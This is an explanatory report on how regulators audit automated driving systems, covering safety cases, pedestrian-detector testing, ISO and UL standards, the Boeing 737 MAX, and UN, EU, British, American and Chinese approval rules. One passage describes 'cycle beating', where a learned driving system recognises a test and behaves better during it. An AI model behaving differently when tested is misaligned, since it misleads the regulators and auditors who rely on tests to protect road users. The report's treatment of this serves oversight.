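| If something fails, the car stops somewhere safe | It did so in all 400 tests in which engineers disabled a sensor or computer | The car notices every dangerous situation of its own making |
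| An update doesn't make the car less safe | Each new version passes 200,000 simulated scenarios before release | The scenarios cover whatever the update changed |

Engineers call a reason to doubt such a claim a defeater. The claim about failures has a serious defeater because, as the ITF points out, an automated car can behave dangerously without any technical fault, for instance by turning into a cycle lane. The fallback would not start in that case, so the 400 successful tests provide no evidence about this danger.

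A safety case can also fail because it omits a necessary claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats a teaching example in which someone tries to convince a father that Tim, a student, can safely drive the father's son to a football match. The argument includes evidence about Tim's driving but nothing about the condition of his car. The Bristol company might similarly leave out the staff who clean the cameras, and an auditor who checks only the stated claims won't notice.

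### Questions about the network

Most of the evidence about the trained network belongs under the claim about pedestrians. If the recordings are a fair sample, detecting all 30,000 pedestrians in them shows with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than about 1 in 10,000. But if 600 of those pedestrians were out at night in the rain, the test shows only that the network misses fewer than about 1 in 200 in those conditions. The ITF warns that a company may collect its data in a neighbourhood that is cheap to operate in but unlike the places where its cars will drive. The auditor therefore needs to know where and when the company made the recordings.

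The result also depends on the labels. Suppose the people who labelled the recordings overlooked another 100 pedestrians in dark clothing, and the network missed them too. The real miss rate would be about 1 in 300, but the test would still show no misses. This could easily happen, because people who are hard for a network to detect are often hard for a labeller to see. An auditor can check the labels by having a second team relabel a random sample without seeing the originals.

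Recordings kept out of training also become a less reliable test with repeated use. If engineers try 40 versions of the network on the same recordings and release the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. The auditor should ask how often the company has used the test, and whether images from the same drive appear in both the training and the test data.

The safety case should list the network's known weaknesses and what the company has done about each. If the list is empty, the company probably didn't look for any. The ITF describes a study of eight pedestrian detectors in which the proportion of children missed was 20% higher than the proportion of adults missed. A company that finds this in its own detector could collect more images of children or make the car drive more slowly near schools.

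### What the standards leave open

Five documents cover different parts of the problem. ISO, the international standards body, published two of them as a "publicly available specification" (PAS) and a "technical specification" (TS), the document types it uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard.

| Document | Subject | A typical question about the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
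| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Could a damaged chip stop its output? |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | When does it miss people while working as designed? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Do its training and test data meet stated safety requirements? |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Does the argument cover the relevant hazards, and has someone independent assessed it? |
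| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of an ADS | How does its performance fit into the evidence for the whole car? |

ISO 21448 matters most when a car hits a pedestrian even though every component works. Engineers following it try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Nobody can count the unknown ones, so the developer has to argue that few remain, which is difficult if rare surprises are as varied as Koopman fears.

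None of the five documents sets a maximum miss rate or crash rate for all automated cars. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a developer to justify its data but doesn't specify how many examples of pedestrians in night-time rain are enough. UL 4600, which Koopman largely wrote, lists many topics for the safety case and leaves the developer to justify its own safety target. This flexibility is reasonable because a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry need different targets, but it means a developer can follow all five documents and still have a weak argument. There is also little experience with the newest documents. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) still listed ISO/TS 5083 as under development.

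An auditor can check every document that a standard requires without learning why those documents should show that the car is safe. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes this criticism and recommends a safety case because it puts the missing reasoning in writing. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that collecting the required documents is no longer enough once a company moves from driver assistance to automated driving. It recommends that developers write the safety argument while they design the car, when they can still change the design if they find a gap.

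*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates arguments about the product from arguments about the process that produced it and about its compliance with standards and laws. The distinction helps an auditor notice when a developer offers one kind of argument in place of another. If the Bristol company has no evidence about how its system handles pedestrians at night, an ISO 26262 certificate is not a substitute.

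### Auditing the company instead of the car

A safety management system is the organisation and procedures a developer uses to find and control risks throughout the product's life. An auditor asks who can stop a release, how reports from the road reach the engineers, and whether people follow the written procedures. One good check is to pick 20 near misses at random from the company's records and trace each to a decision, a software change and a test of that change. If six of the reports led to no decision or action, the company has a problem, even if its written procedures are sound.

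These findings can remain useful after a software update, unlike test results. In comments to NHTSA, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supported requiring both a safety management system and a safety case, because developers need structured processes to keep their safety claims valid as the software changes.

*Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence* (Kemp, 2018) argues that a rigorous development process overseen by a competent regulator is the only practicable route, because neither testing prototypes nor analysing millions of lines of code can show that a car is safe. Kemp also noted that this process has to run from the beginning. If nobody recorded who checked the labels in the first training set, an auditor can't recover that information later.

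But Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out that showing compliance with a process doesn't ensure that there is enough evidence to support the safety claim. For example, the Bristol company might perfectly follow a labelling procedure that doesn't mention people in wheelchairs. The auditor also depends on the company's records, which companies sometimes withhold. California's regulators concluded that Cruise had done this.

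### How well do reviewers find flaws?

Reviewing a safety case takes a lot of time. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that reviewers may have to extract the argument from hundreds of pages, and that the safety case's writers may assume reviewers know the system as well as they do.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, examines how much faulty reasoning careful readers find in safety cases. Two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases, or the main parts of them. Two cases concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a Swiss underground store for radioactive waste.

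Two reviewers found 15 and 18 fallacies in nine pages of an argument about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft. Only four were on both lists, so they found 29 in total. These counts exaggerate their disagreement, because the argument repeated one bad inference many times and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few. Excluding that type of fallacy leaves 13, none of which appears on both lists.

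The repeated mistake was to cite evidence that didn't support the claim. For example, the argument included four statements meant to show that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of them were only statements that someone had specified parts of the training. A driving developer would make the same mistake by citing its labelling guidelines as evidence that the labels are correct.

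In the other air traffic case, the reviewers found 14 fallacies in two pages. One, which both reviewers noticed, was to infer that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to the next. Motional's test car had a similar gap between perception and planning. The reviewers found far fewer problems in the waste store's safety case. One found none, and the other found three, one of which they later agreed was sound reasoning.

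The researchers hadn't planted the flaws, so nobody knows how many both reviewers missed. The reviewers also judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe, and two people are a very small sample. Even so, the results are a good reason for an authority to have at least two people review a safety case separately.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", and they found almost no serious research on whether engineers would achieve more by putting the effort into other safety work. They don't conclude that safety cases are useless, since such research is hard to do. The main alternative is to rely on standards for safety-critical software, but Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether these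 "work" either.

Language models may eventually make reviews faster. *LLMs as Judges* compared four models and found DeepSeek-R1 and GPT 4.1 the best at reviewing, but the models sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to be useful. Newer models may do better. However, Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing them helps engineers understand their system better, and a company that automates the writing could lose that benefit.

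### Making claims easier to disprove

The people who write a safety case usually want the car to go on sale, and they tend to look for evidence that it should. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their list of fallacies because it is unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument, but it can still influence which tests a company runs and which results it cites.

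One remedy is to make the developer list possible defeaters and answer each one. Before opening the company's file, the auditor can also decide what evidence would justify the Bristol claim, which makes missing evidence easier to notice. Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right objection. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to suggest more objections.

An auditor can check the developer's test results by repeating some of the tests. In a hypothetical example in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020), the assessor flags a test if it gets a worse result than the developer reported, even if the car passes. A better result is less worrying, because the developer may have reported its worst run.

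An auditor who repeats a small sample of the developer's tests can detect widespread misreporting but may easily miss occasional errors. If 1% of 5,000 reported results are wrong, repeating 60 tests at random gives a 45% chance of finding an error. Repeating 300 raises the chance to about 95%. Repeating reported tests won't reveal those that the developer ran and left out, so the auditor also needs the complete test log or the right to choose new scenarios.

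A claim in the safety case may turn out to be false after approval, so UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether particular claims hold on the road. Suppose the Bristol company claims its system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. Each month, its staff could review recordings of 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrians. If the miss rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, they would find one miss on average, and five or more less than 0.4% of the time. Finding five would be strong evidence against the claim, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

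The company has to choose the threshold in advance and say what it will do if the car exceeds it. Otherwise it can explain away the five misses. The car can't count its own misses, because it has no record of a pedestrian it never detected. People or separate sensors have to find them, and they won't find them all.

### Who pays the examiner?

In Europe, the manufacturer usually pays the technical service that assesses its vehicle and often has several to choose from. A service known for asking difficult questions may lose customers. Under ISO 26262, even the most independent assessor can work for the carmaker, as long as the department responsible for the product does not control that person. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent assessment, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

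British railways have a stricter arrangement in which, according to Kemp, an independent body underwrites the proof that a new train is safe before a regulator receives it. For a train's electrical and electronic systems, this can cost millions of pounds and take more than a year. Kemp expected an automated car to need much more work because it is far more complex. A developer that updates its software every four weeks will release about a dozen versions during a year-long review. The railway model might work for a first approval and for the developer's methods, but it is too slow for every update.

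Having the developer pay for the audit isn't necessarily a problem. The ITF suggests that authorities could charge certification fees to build their own expertise. If the fee is fixed and the authority chooses the examiner, the examiner has little to gain by pleasing the developer.

### Who has the skills?

The ITF finds that the necessary skills are concentrated in the private sector. It accepts that authorities may use outside experts but insists that they also need their own understanding of AI and automated vehicles. This is sensible because an official who can't follow an expert's report can't judge it. The findings draw on a 2023 expert roundtable, so they don't show how many specialists authorities lack.

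Kemp noted that in 2018 Britain's aviation regulator had 930 employees and its rail regulator had 290, and he thought a regulator for automated vehicles would also have to be a large professional organisation. He described the specialists needed to analyse driving software as scarce and expensive. Industry is short of experienced people too, which the nine safety experts interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) named as one of the main difficulties with safety cases.

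Authorities also have to keep the people they train. Any developer would want to hire an engineer who has spent two years learning to audit perception systems, and could probably pay her more. She may be hoping for an offer from the company she is examining. A compulsory waiting period before she can join it would reduce the conflict of interest, but would also make the public job less attractive. Countries that recognise one another's approvals could share a team of examiners rather than compete for the same few people.

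### Testing without taking the secrets away

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their data and weights secret. The ITF notes that large firms want to protect their market position and start-ups their competitive edge, but that trade secrets are less of an obstacle when developers share information with a public authority. The ITF suggests that a regulator or an independent third party could investigate crashes without revealing more than safety requires.

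An examiner may not need a copy of the network. Inspecting the weights rarely shows that a network is safe, so running new tests is usually more useful. The examiner could bring recordings that the developer has never seen, run the network on them using the developer's computers, and leave with only the results. This would keep the weights secret, and the examiner could delete the recordings afterwards so that the test stays secret too. The examiner would also have to confirm that the network is the one installed in the cars, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the software. A search for adversarial inputs does need the weights, but the examiner can do it on the developer's premises.

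Access to the recordings raises a privacy problem, because they show faces and number plates. Removing these can affect the test. A participant in the ITF's roundtable reported that models showed biased performance on anonymised images, so an examiner who receives only such recordings may measure something different from what the car does on the street. For many questions, though, the examiner needs only information about the recordings. For example, a table of when and where the company made each one would show how many came from rainy nights.

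### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Guidehouse Insights' *Self-Certification of Transportation Safety Is Bound to Fail* blames modified control systems that Boeing "had been allowed to self-certify were safe". The quoted phrase is slightly misleading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

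The control software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the final version. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction.

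A regulator of automated cars could easily repeat parts of this. It would depend on the developer's engineers to explain the system, and they might not mention a late change that seemed minor to them. Software updates create many more opportunities for such changes than aircraft design does. Any safety case that relies on a remote operator to rescue the car within a few seconds also rests on an assumption like the one about pilots.

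The Boeing comparison fits the rules for cars less well. A European technical service is normally a separate organisation, so its staff are more independent of the manufacturer than the Boeing employees were. Under American self-certification, the regulator gives no approval that it could delegate, so developers are in this respect freer than Boeing was.

A trained network is also harder to judge from its design documents than MCAS was. Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, and an independent expert with the complete design documents could have seen that it depended on one sensor. The same expert could not learn from design documents that a trained network fails to recognise people in reflective clothing, because the developer may not know it either. At best, the expert would notice that the developer had never tested for it.

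## What do the rules require an authority to examine?

Government rules for automated driving concentrate on the developer's organisation, its safety case and how the finished car drives. UN vehicle experts have argued since at least 2021 about whether an authority should examine the AI as well. Their answer affects dozens of countries, because members of the 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals.

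### Should there be rules for the AI itself?

In February 2021, Russia sent a paper on AI to GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), Russia wanted to treat AI as software, and therefore as a design feature of the car. UN vehicle rules usually state how a part must perform and leave its design to the manufacturer, so on this view they should contain no requirements for AI as such, and auditors could deal with its risks when they audit the manufacturer. The Russian expert also said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems.

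CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, disputed the word "impossible", because black-box testing and statistical methods already existed. Both sides were partly right, since nobody can prove that a detector will recognise every pedestrian, but a test on a fair sample can show that it rarely misses one in similar conditions. Russia's doubt does not seem to justify fewer rules, however. If nobody could verify what an AI system does, an authority would have a reason to restrict where it may drive or to refuse approval.

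CLEPA also raised the problem of cars that keep learning individually after sale. If 10,000 cars each learned from their own trips, there would soon be 10,000 different networks that the authority had never examined. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises a GRVA meeting in September 2022, where the expert from the International Telecommunication Union said that developers would need to freeze AI software and test it before deployment. OICA, the international carmakers' organisation, agreed that a new version needs approval before deployment if it is relevant to the type approval.

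The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, preferred to judge AI by its behaviour rather than its internal workings. FIA Region I's *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023) calls this black-box approach "a critical methodology for safety" and recommends real-world tests, simulations and audits. But the federation also wanted to allow only narrow AI that learns from labelled examples and doesn't keep learning while the car is in use. An examiner can't enforce those limits with a black-box test, because they have to ask the developer how it trained the network. The limits would also exclude some newer driving models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which contains a language model and which its developers trained partly with rewards.

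The FIA also demanded that authorities be able to detect "cycle beating", in which software recognises a test and behaves better during it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to do this in emissions tests. A learned driving system could develop this behaviour without anyone intending it. A dummy on a moving platform doesn't look quite like a person, and a network trained partly on recordings from test tracks may learn to respond especially well to dummies.

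The French expert described transparency as the basis for trust in AI and said it was important to be able to check that such systems work properly. The American expert questioned the need to regulate AI at all. Transparency can mean access to the network or knowledge of how the developer built and tested it. Knowledge of the building and testing is currently more useful to an authority, because explanations of what happens inside a network often don't match what it actually computes.

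### A frame of reference for auditors

By 2025, manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) summarises a British and German proposal for a UN working group on the subject. It states that authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes" and that AI laws covering every industry may not suit cars.

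WP.29, the UN forum to which GRVA reports, agreed in March 2025 to set up the group. Under the proposal, the group would review existing research and standards, write guidance on good practice, recommend whether to publish it, and consider what further work is needed. Its tasks do not include writing binding rules, although the EU's delegate insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether governments want such rules later.

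The group's original one-year plan proved too ambitious, and WP.29 revised its terms in March 2026. Sweden supported the change, but its delegate said someone would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI. Governments had created the group a year earlier because of much the same problem.

By the spring of 2026, the group had drafted definitions, examples of use and a list of guiding questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). A first combined draft explained what AI is, its benefits and risks in cars, and emerging practices for managing those risks. In June, WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year. The group is due to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is still open whether the section on AI risks should include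 human oversight and controllability, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as a question for a meeting on 14 December.

If an examiner learns that a developer trained its pedestrian detector on 20 million images, the examiner has no UN guidance on what to ask next. ISO's documents suggest some questions, such as where the images came from, but they don't specify what answer is good enough.

### The two UN regulations

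WP.29 adopted two closely related texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of the 1958 agreement, such as Britain, Japan and the EU countries, and requires an authority to approve the vehicle type. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for members of the 1998 agreement, which include the United States and China. A GTR has no force until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members should begin incorporating all or part of the GTR, and that a country that finds it can't must tell WP.29 why in writing.

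According to GlobalAutoRegs, the GTR requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test its ADS in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and write a safety case covering the whole driving task. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their safety. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must use validated simulators and equip their cars with data recorders.

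Most of the evidence therefore comes from the manufacturer, which runs the tests and writes the safety case. The authority audits the safety management system and assesses the safety case. It may also require demonstrations, further audits or more tests, as Sidley notes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods with pass marks.

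This approach avoids a fixed list of tests that developers could tune their systems to. But two competent authorities may reach different verdicts on the same safety case, and because other countries recognise the approval, a manufacturer has an incentive to apply to the less demanding authority. Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that merely receive an approval, and the British delegate replied that it applied only to those that grant one. A country that accepts another country's approval therefore relies heavily on the skill of that country's examiners.

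The duties listed for the GTR do not include inspecting the network's weights or internal activity. There also appear to be no special requirements for end-to-end systems, judging by a later paper that Japan presented to the drafting group in October 2026 (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how these systems reach decisions, that results are hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements for end-to-end systems, and finally consider changes to the regulations. There would be little point in discussing such requirements if the regulations already specified how an authority should examine these networks.

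Reproducibility is probably the easiest of Japan's three concerns to turn into a requirement. An authority could require the developer to keep each released version of the network, record the sensor data around a crash, and show that the same version produces the same commands from the same data. An investigator could then remove an object from the recording and run the network again. This wouldn't explain every decision, but it would allow the kind of experiment that Motional's engineers did with the traffic cone.

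The regulations also have gaps unrelated to AI. Britain reported in the autumn of 2026 that some safety requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. As the text stands, an authority can find a requirement that a manufacturer must meet but no instructions for checking it. The European Commission's list of items that need further work includes testing whether a safety case is suitable.

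The definition of a road user is unsettled. It determines which collisions a safety case has to address. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some asked whether including animals would require a car to respond to insects. They agreed to look at the proposal again later.

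Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations gave governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Connected Automated Driving wrongly reported in July that this would take about a month. Even if the regulation passes, a country can object or give notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect.

The first applications may therefore arrive before the guidance. A document on how to interpret the two texts will go to a vote in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and the AI group's document is due three months later. Some delegations wanted the guidance sooner, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their national consultations. In the meantime, authorities can take questions to a new series of UN workshops on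 implementation, the first of which was held on 15 October 2026. OICA, which represents carmakers, and the TÜV Association, which represents German testing organisations, provide the secretaries. Both know the subject well, but their members also have an interest in how the regulation is interpreted.

### When the network changes

An approval covers a particular version of the software. UN Regulation No. 156, which deals with software updates, requires the manufacturer to work out whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority to extend the approval before releasing the update. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update under its own procedures, which the authority has audited.

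This works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can trace what a change affects. A higher top speed requires an extension, but new colours on the navigation screen don't. But suppose a developer adds 50,000 images of roadworks to its training data and retrains the network. The sensors, permitted roads and list of functions stay the same, but every weight might have changed. If only new functions counted as relevant, the authority would never see this update. If any changed weight counted, a developer that retrains its network every four weeks would need 13 extensions a year.

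According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN experts have left the treatment of system updates, including thresholds, for further work. One sensible criterion would be how much an update changes the car's behaviour. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and scenarios, and the authority could examine any update that makes the car drive differently in more than a stated share of them. Like other tests, this comparison would reveal only changes in the situations it covers.

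The Netherlands has proposed another solution, an "AI management system" alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Auditors would check how the company handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and the need to re-approve model updates.

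The Dutch proposal would make frequent updates practical, and an authority could judge the company's procedures without understanding each network. Similarly, American medical device regulators already let a manufacturer agree with them in advance which changes it will make to an AI model and how it will test them. However, the Dutch proposal would replace a check on the product with a check on the company, and a careful company can still release a faulty network. It would be safer if the authority could also test any update with its own scenarios, even if it did so only occasionally.

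Updates become more complicated when a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier. The British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have raised the possibility of approving an ADS separately from the car, as authorities already do for tyres and lamps. An examiner could then audit the supplier once instead of repeating the work for each brand that uses its system. But they also warn that it is hard to split the requirements, that companies may withhold information, and that legal responsibility may become unclear. A network that works with one car's cameras may also perform worse when another manufacturer mounts them 30 centimetres lower, so the system would still need some validation in each vehicle.

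### What manufacturers must report

Since no test before approval can show how rarely an ADS kills someone, the UN and EU rules require manufacturers to keep gathering evidence afterwards. The EU regulation separates two duties: in-service monitoring, which means collecting data on how safely the system performs in the field, and in-service reporting, which means giving such data to the authority. The difference matters because a company may know about thousands of near misses that it doesn't have to report.

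What a company has to report depends on definitions in the new UN texts, and these need correcting. In October 2026, Britain listed more than 20 faults in the texts, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, some units and calculations are undefined, and two reporting templates divide the damaged areas of a vehicle differently. These faults could lead two manufacturers to describe the same crash differently, and an authority comparing their reports might mistake a difference in reporting for a difference in safety.

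The Commission wants objective criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. Cars measure delta-V automatically, so a threshold is easy to apply. But it works badly for pedestrians and cyclists, the people most at risk, because hitting them barely slows the car. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 80 kg with her bicycle, and carries her along, its speed falls from 36 km/h to 36 × 1,800 / 1,880 = 34.5 km/h. That is a delta-V of only 1.5 km/h, about the same as from a light touch on the brakes. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists therefore need their own criterion.

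The Commission has also studied indicators that might give a warning before anyone gets hurt. It compared 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes with normal driving in SHRP2, a large set of recordings of people in the United States driving their own cars. An indicator's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

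A score of 0.883 is good, but it doesn't mean that the indicator can predict crashes. If the readings follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes also flags about 20% of normal driving. If one recorded stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the indicator would raise about 20,000 false alarms for every crash. The indicator is more useful for comparing whole fleets. If the share of driving at a short distance rose from 20% to 23% after an update, the authority could ask why, long before there were enough crashes to count. The recordings are also of human drivers, and an ADS may not give the same warning signs before it crashes. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit her while keeping a safe distance from every vehicle.

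Investigators of individual crashes will depend on the data recorder. UN recommendations, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have it store when someone switched the system on or off, when the car left its operational design domain, and what the fallback did. Around a collision, it would also store the car's movements and sensor information. These records can establish whether the ADS was driving and what it did. Investigators can explore why the network behaved that way only if the recorder keeps enough sensor data for them to run the network again.

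The Commission has proposed explicitly linking the findings in these reports to corrective action and a review of the approval. Without an agreed point at which an authority reopens the approval, a manufacturer can submit accurate reports for years without the authority acting on them. The Commission has also proposed an emergency plan for failures that affect an entire fleet. Both proposals would strengthen the regulation considerably.

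### The European Union's own rules

The EU has approved driverless vehicles under a European Commission regulation since 2022. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a prepared facility.

The manufacturer's file must contain the specifications, the acceptance criteria, a description of what happens when something fails, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also explain in the file how it chose normal, critical and failure scenarios. Critical scenarios are defined to include low sun that dazzles the cameras and unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. The file must also describe the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". This is probably the requirement most closely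 related to the network itself, but a manufacturer could meet it with a short description of how it trained the system.

The EU regulation gives the authority a more definite set of tests than the UN approach does. The European Commission's list contains ten groups of test scenarios, seven on a track and three on the road, starting with lane keeping and lane changing. Other provisions cover varying the test parameters, modifying the system for a test, and the auditors' competence. The manufacturer needs a separate certificate for its safety management system.

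The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published a guide to the regulation in 2024, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, eds., 2024). JRC (2025) describes two additions, one on safety management and remote operation, and the other on the authority's own tests and the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Authorities waited about three years after the regulation was adopted for shared guidance on their own tests, which suggests that the UN's guidance will also take time to mature.

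The Commission had planned to adopt requirements for approving fully automated vehicles in unlimited numbers by July 2024. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 lifted the limit on numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026). Parking is a reasonable place to start because the cars move very slowly in prepared facilities. Europalov notes that the amendment also extends the rules beyond vehicles that a human can also drive and brings the rules closer to the UN's.

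An EU approval does not determine where the car may drive, because member states can still regulate traffic and local transport services. Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, concludes that national rules on traffic, liability and use are also necessary. A robotaxi could therefore have EU approval and still have no legal way to carry passengers in Stockholm.

### A laboratory on public roads?

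One objection to rules that rely on in-service monitoring is that they allow a continuing experiment on public roads. The authority approves a car before anyone knows how often it kills people, and the missing evidence then comes from driving it among the public. Passengers can choose another taxi, but pedestrians can't opt out, even though an ordinary medical trial would require their consent.

The law distinguishes testing from approved use, but every software update to an approved car still puts a version on the road about which some facts are unknown. *Guidelines on a Uniform EU-Wide Procedure* (2024), a draft discussed by EU experts, explains that the approval regulations include provisions for demonstrating a vehicle's performance on public roads but don't provide the legal basis for such tests. A developer needs separate permission to test until the authority has approved the car.

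The best reply is that only cars in regular use can supply the missing evidence, because comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Doctors face the same problem with new medicines, whose rarest side effects appear only after millions of people have taken them. Keeping automated cars off the road until the evidence is complete would also expose pedestrians to a risk they haven't agreed to, because human drivers would continue to hit them.

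This reply is convincing if three conditions hold. The earlier evidence must make it likely that the car is at least as safe as the drivers it replaces, the number of cars must grow no faster than the evidence, and somebody must be able to stop the deployment. Limits on how many vehicles a manufacturer may sell help with the second condition. Medical trials normally meet the third with rules, agreed in advance, about when to end the trial. The Commission's proposal to link in-service findings to a review of the approval would bring the UN regulation closer to that. Until there is such a link, deployment is less well controlled than a laboratory experiment.

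Public roads also affect how the car applies the law. *The normativity of automated driving* (Eriksson, 2017) examined how developers embed legal norms in technology. Traffic law often requires judgement. For example, drivers must leave enough room when they overtake a cyclist. In a conventional program, an engineer has to choose a number, such as 1.5 metres, and an authority can object to it. A planner that learns from recordings of human driving may adopt whatever distance those drivers usually left. Nobody has decided that this distance is acceptable, but approving the system in effect endorses it for every car in the fleet. An authority could ask the developer to measure the distances its cars leave and justify them.

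### Britain, the United States and China

National systems differ most in who makes the first decision and how easily somebody can reverse it.

| Rules | Who decides | Main evidence | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority of one member country | Management-system audit, safety case, test results | Manufacturer monitors and reports |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Manufacturer's file, management-system certificate, authority's tests | Manufacturer reports to the authority |
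| Great Britain's 2024 Act | Transport Secretary | Whether the vehicle passes a legal test of self-driving | Government can change, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| United States, federal | Manufacturer | Its own declaration that the vehicle meets existing standards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| China | Industry ministry | Tests and documents, with a national standard that builds on the GTR | Monitoring, and approval of relevant updates |

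In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step separate from type approval. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its manufacturer designed or adapted it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally, in stated places and circumstances, without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

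These definitions leave most of the technical judgement to the government, much as the UN approach leaves it to approval authorities. The Act is stronger on responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have an organisation responsible for how it drives, and withholding safety information from the government can be a criminal offence. An authority that can't interpret the network depends on the developer's honesty, so a penalty for concealment is arguably more valuable here than another test. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to Britain by providing a uniform approach to approval. A foreign approval would not settle whether the car passes the British test on British roads.

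In the United States, no federal authority assesses an ADS before sale. The main exception is for vehicles that can't meet standards written for cars with a driver, for example because they have no steering wheel. Their manufacturer can ask NHTSA to exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Some states require their own permits, and California can suspend a company's permission to operate there. Apart from these state requirements, a company whose car meets all the existing standards can put a new driving network on the market without showing anyone a safety case.

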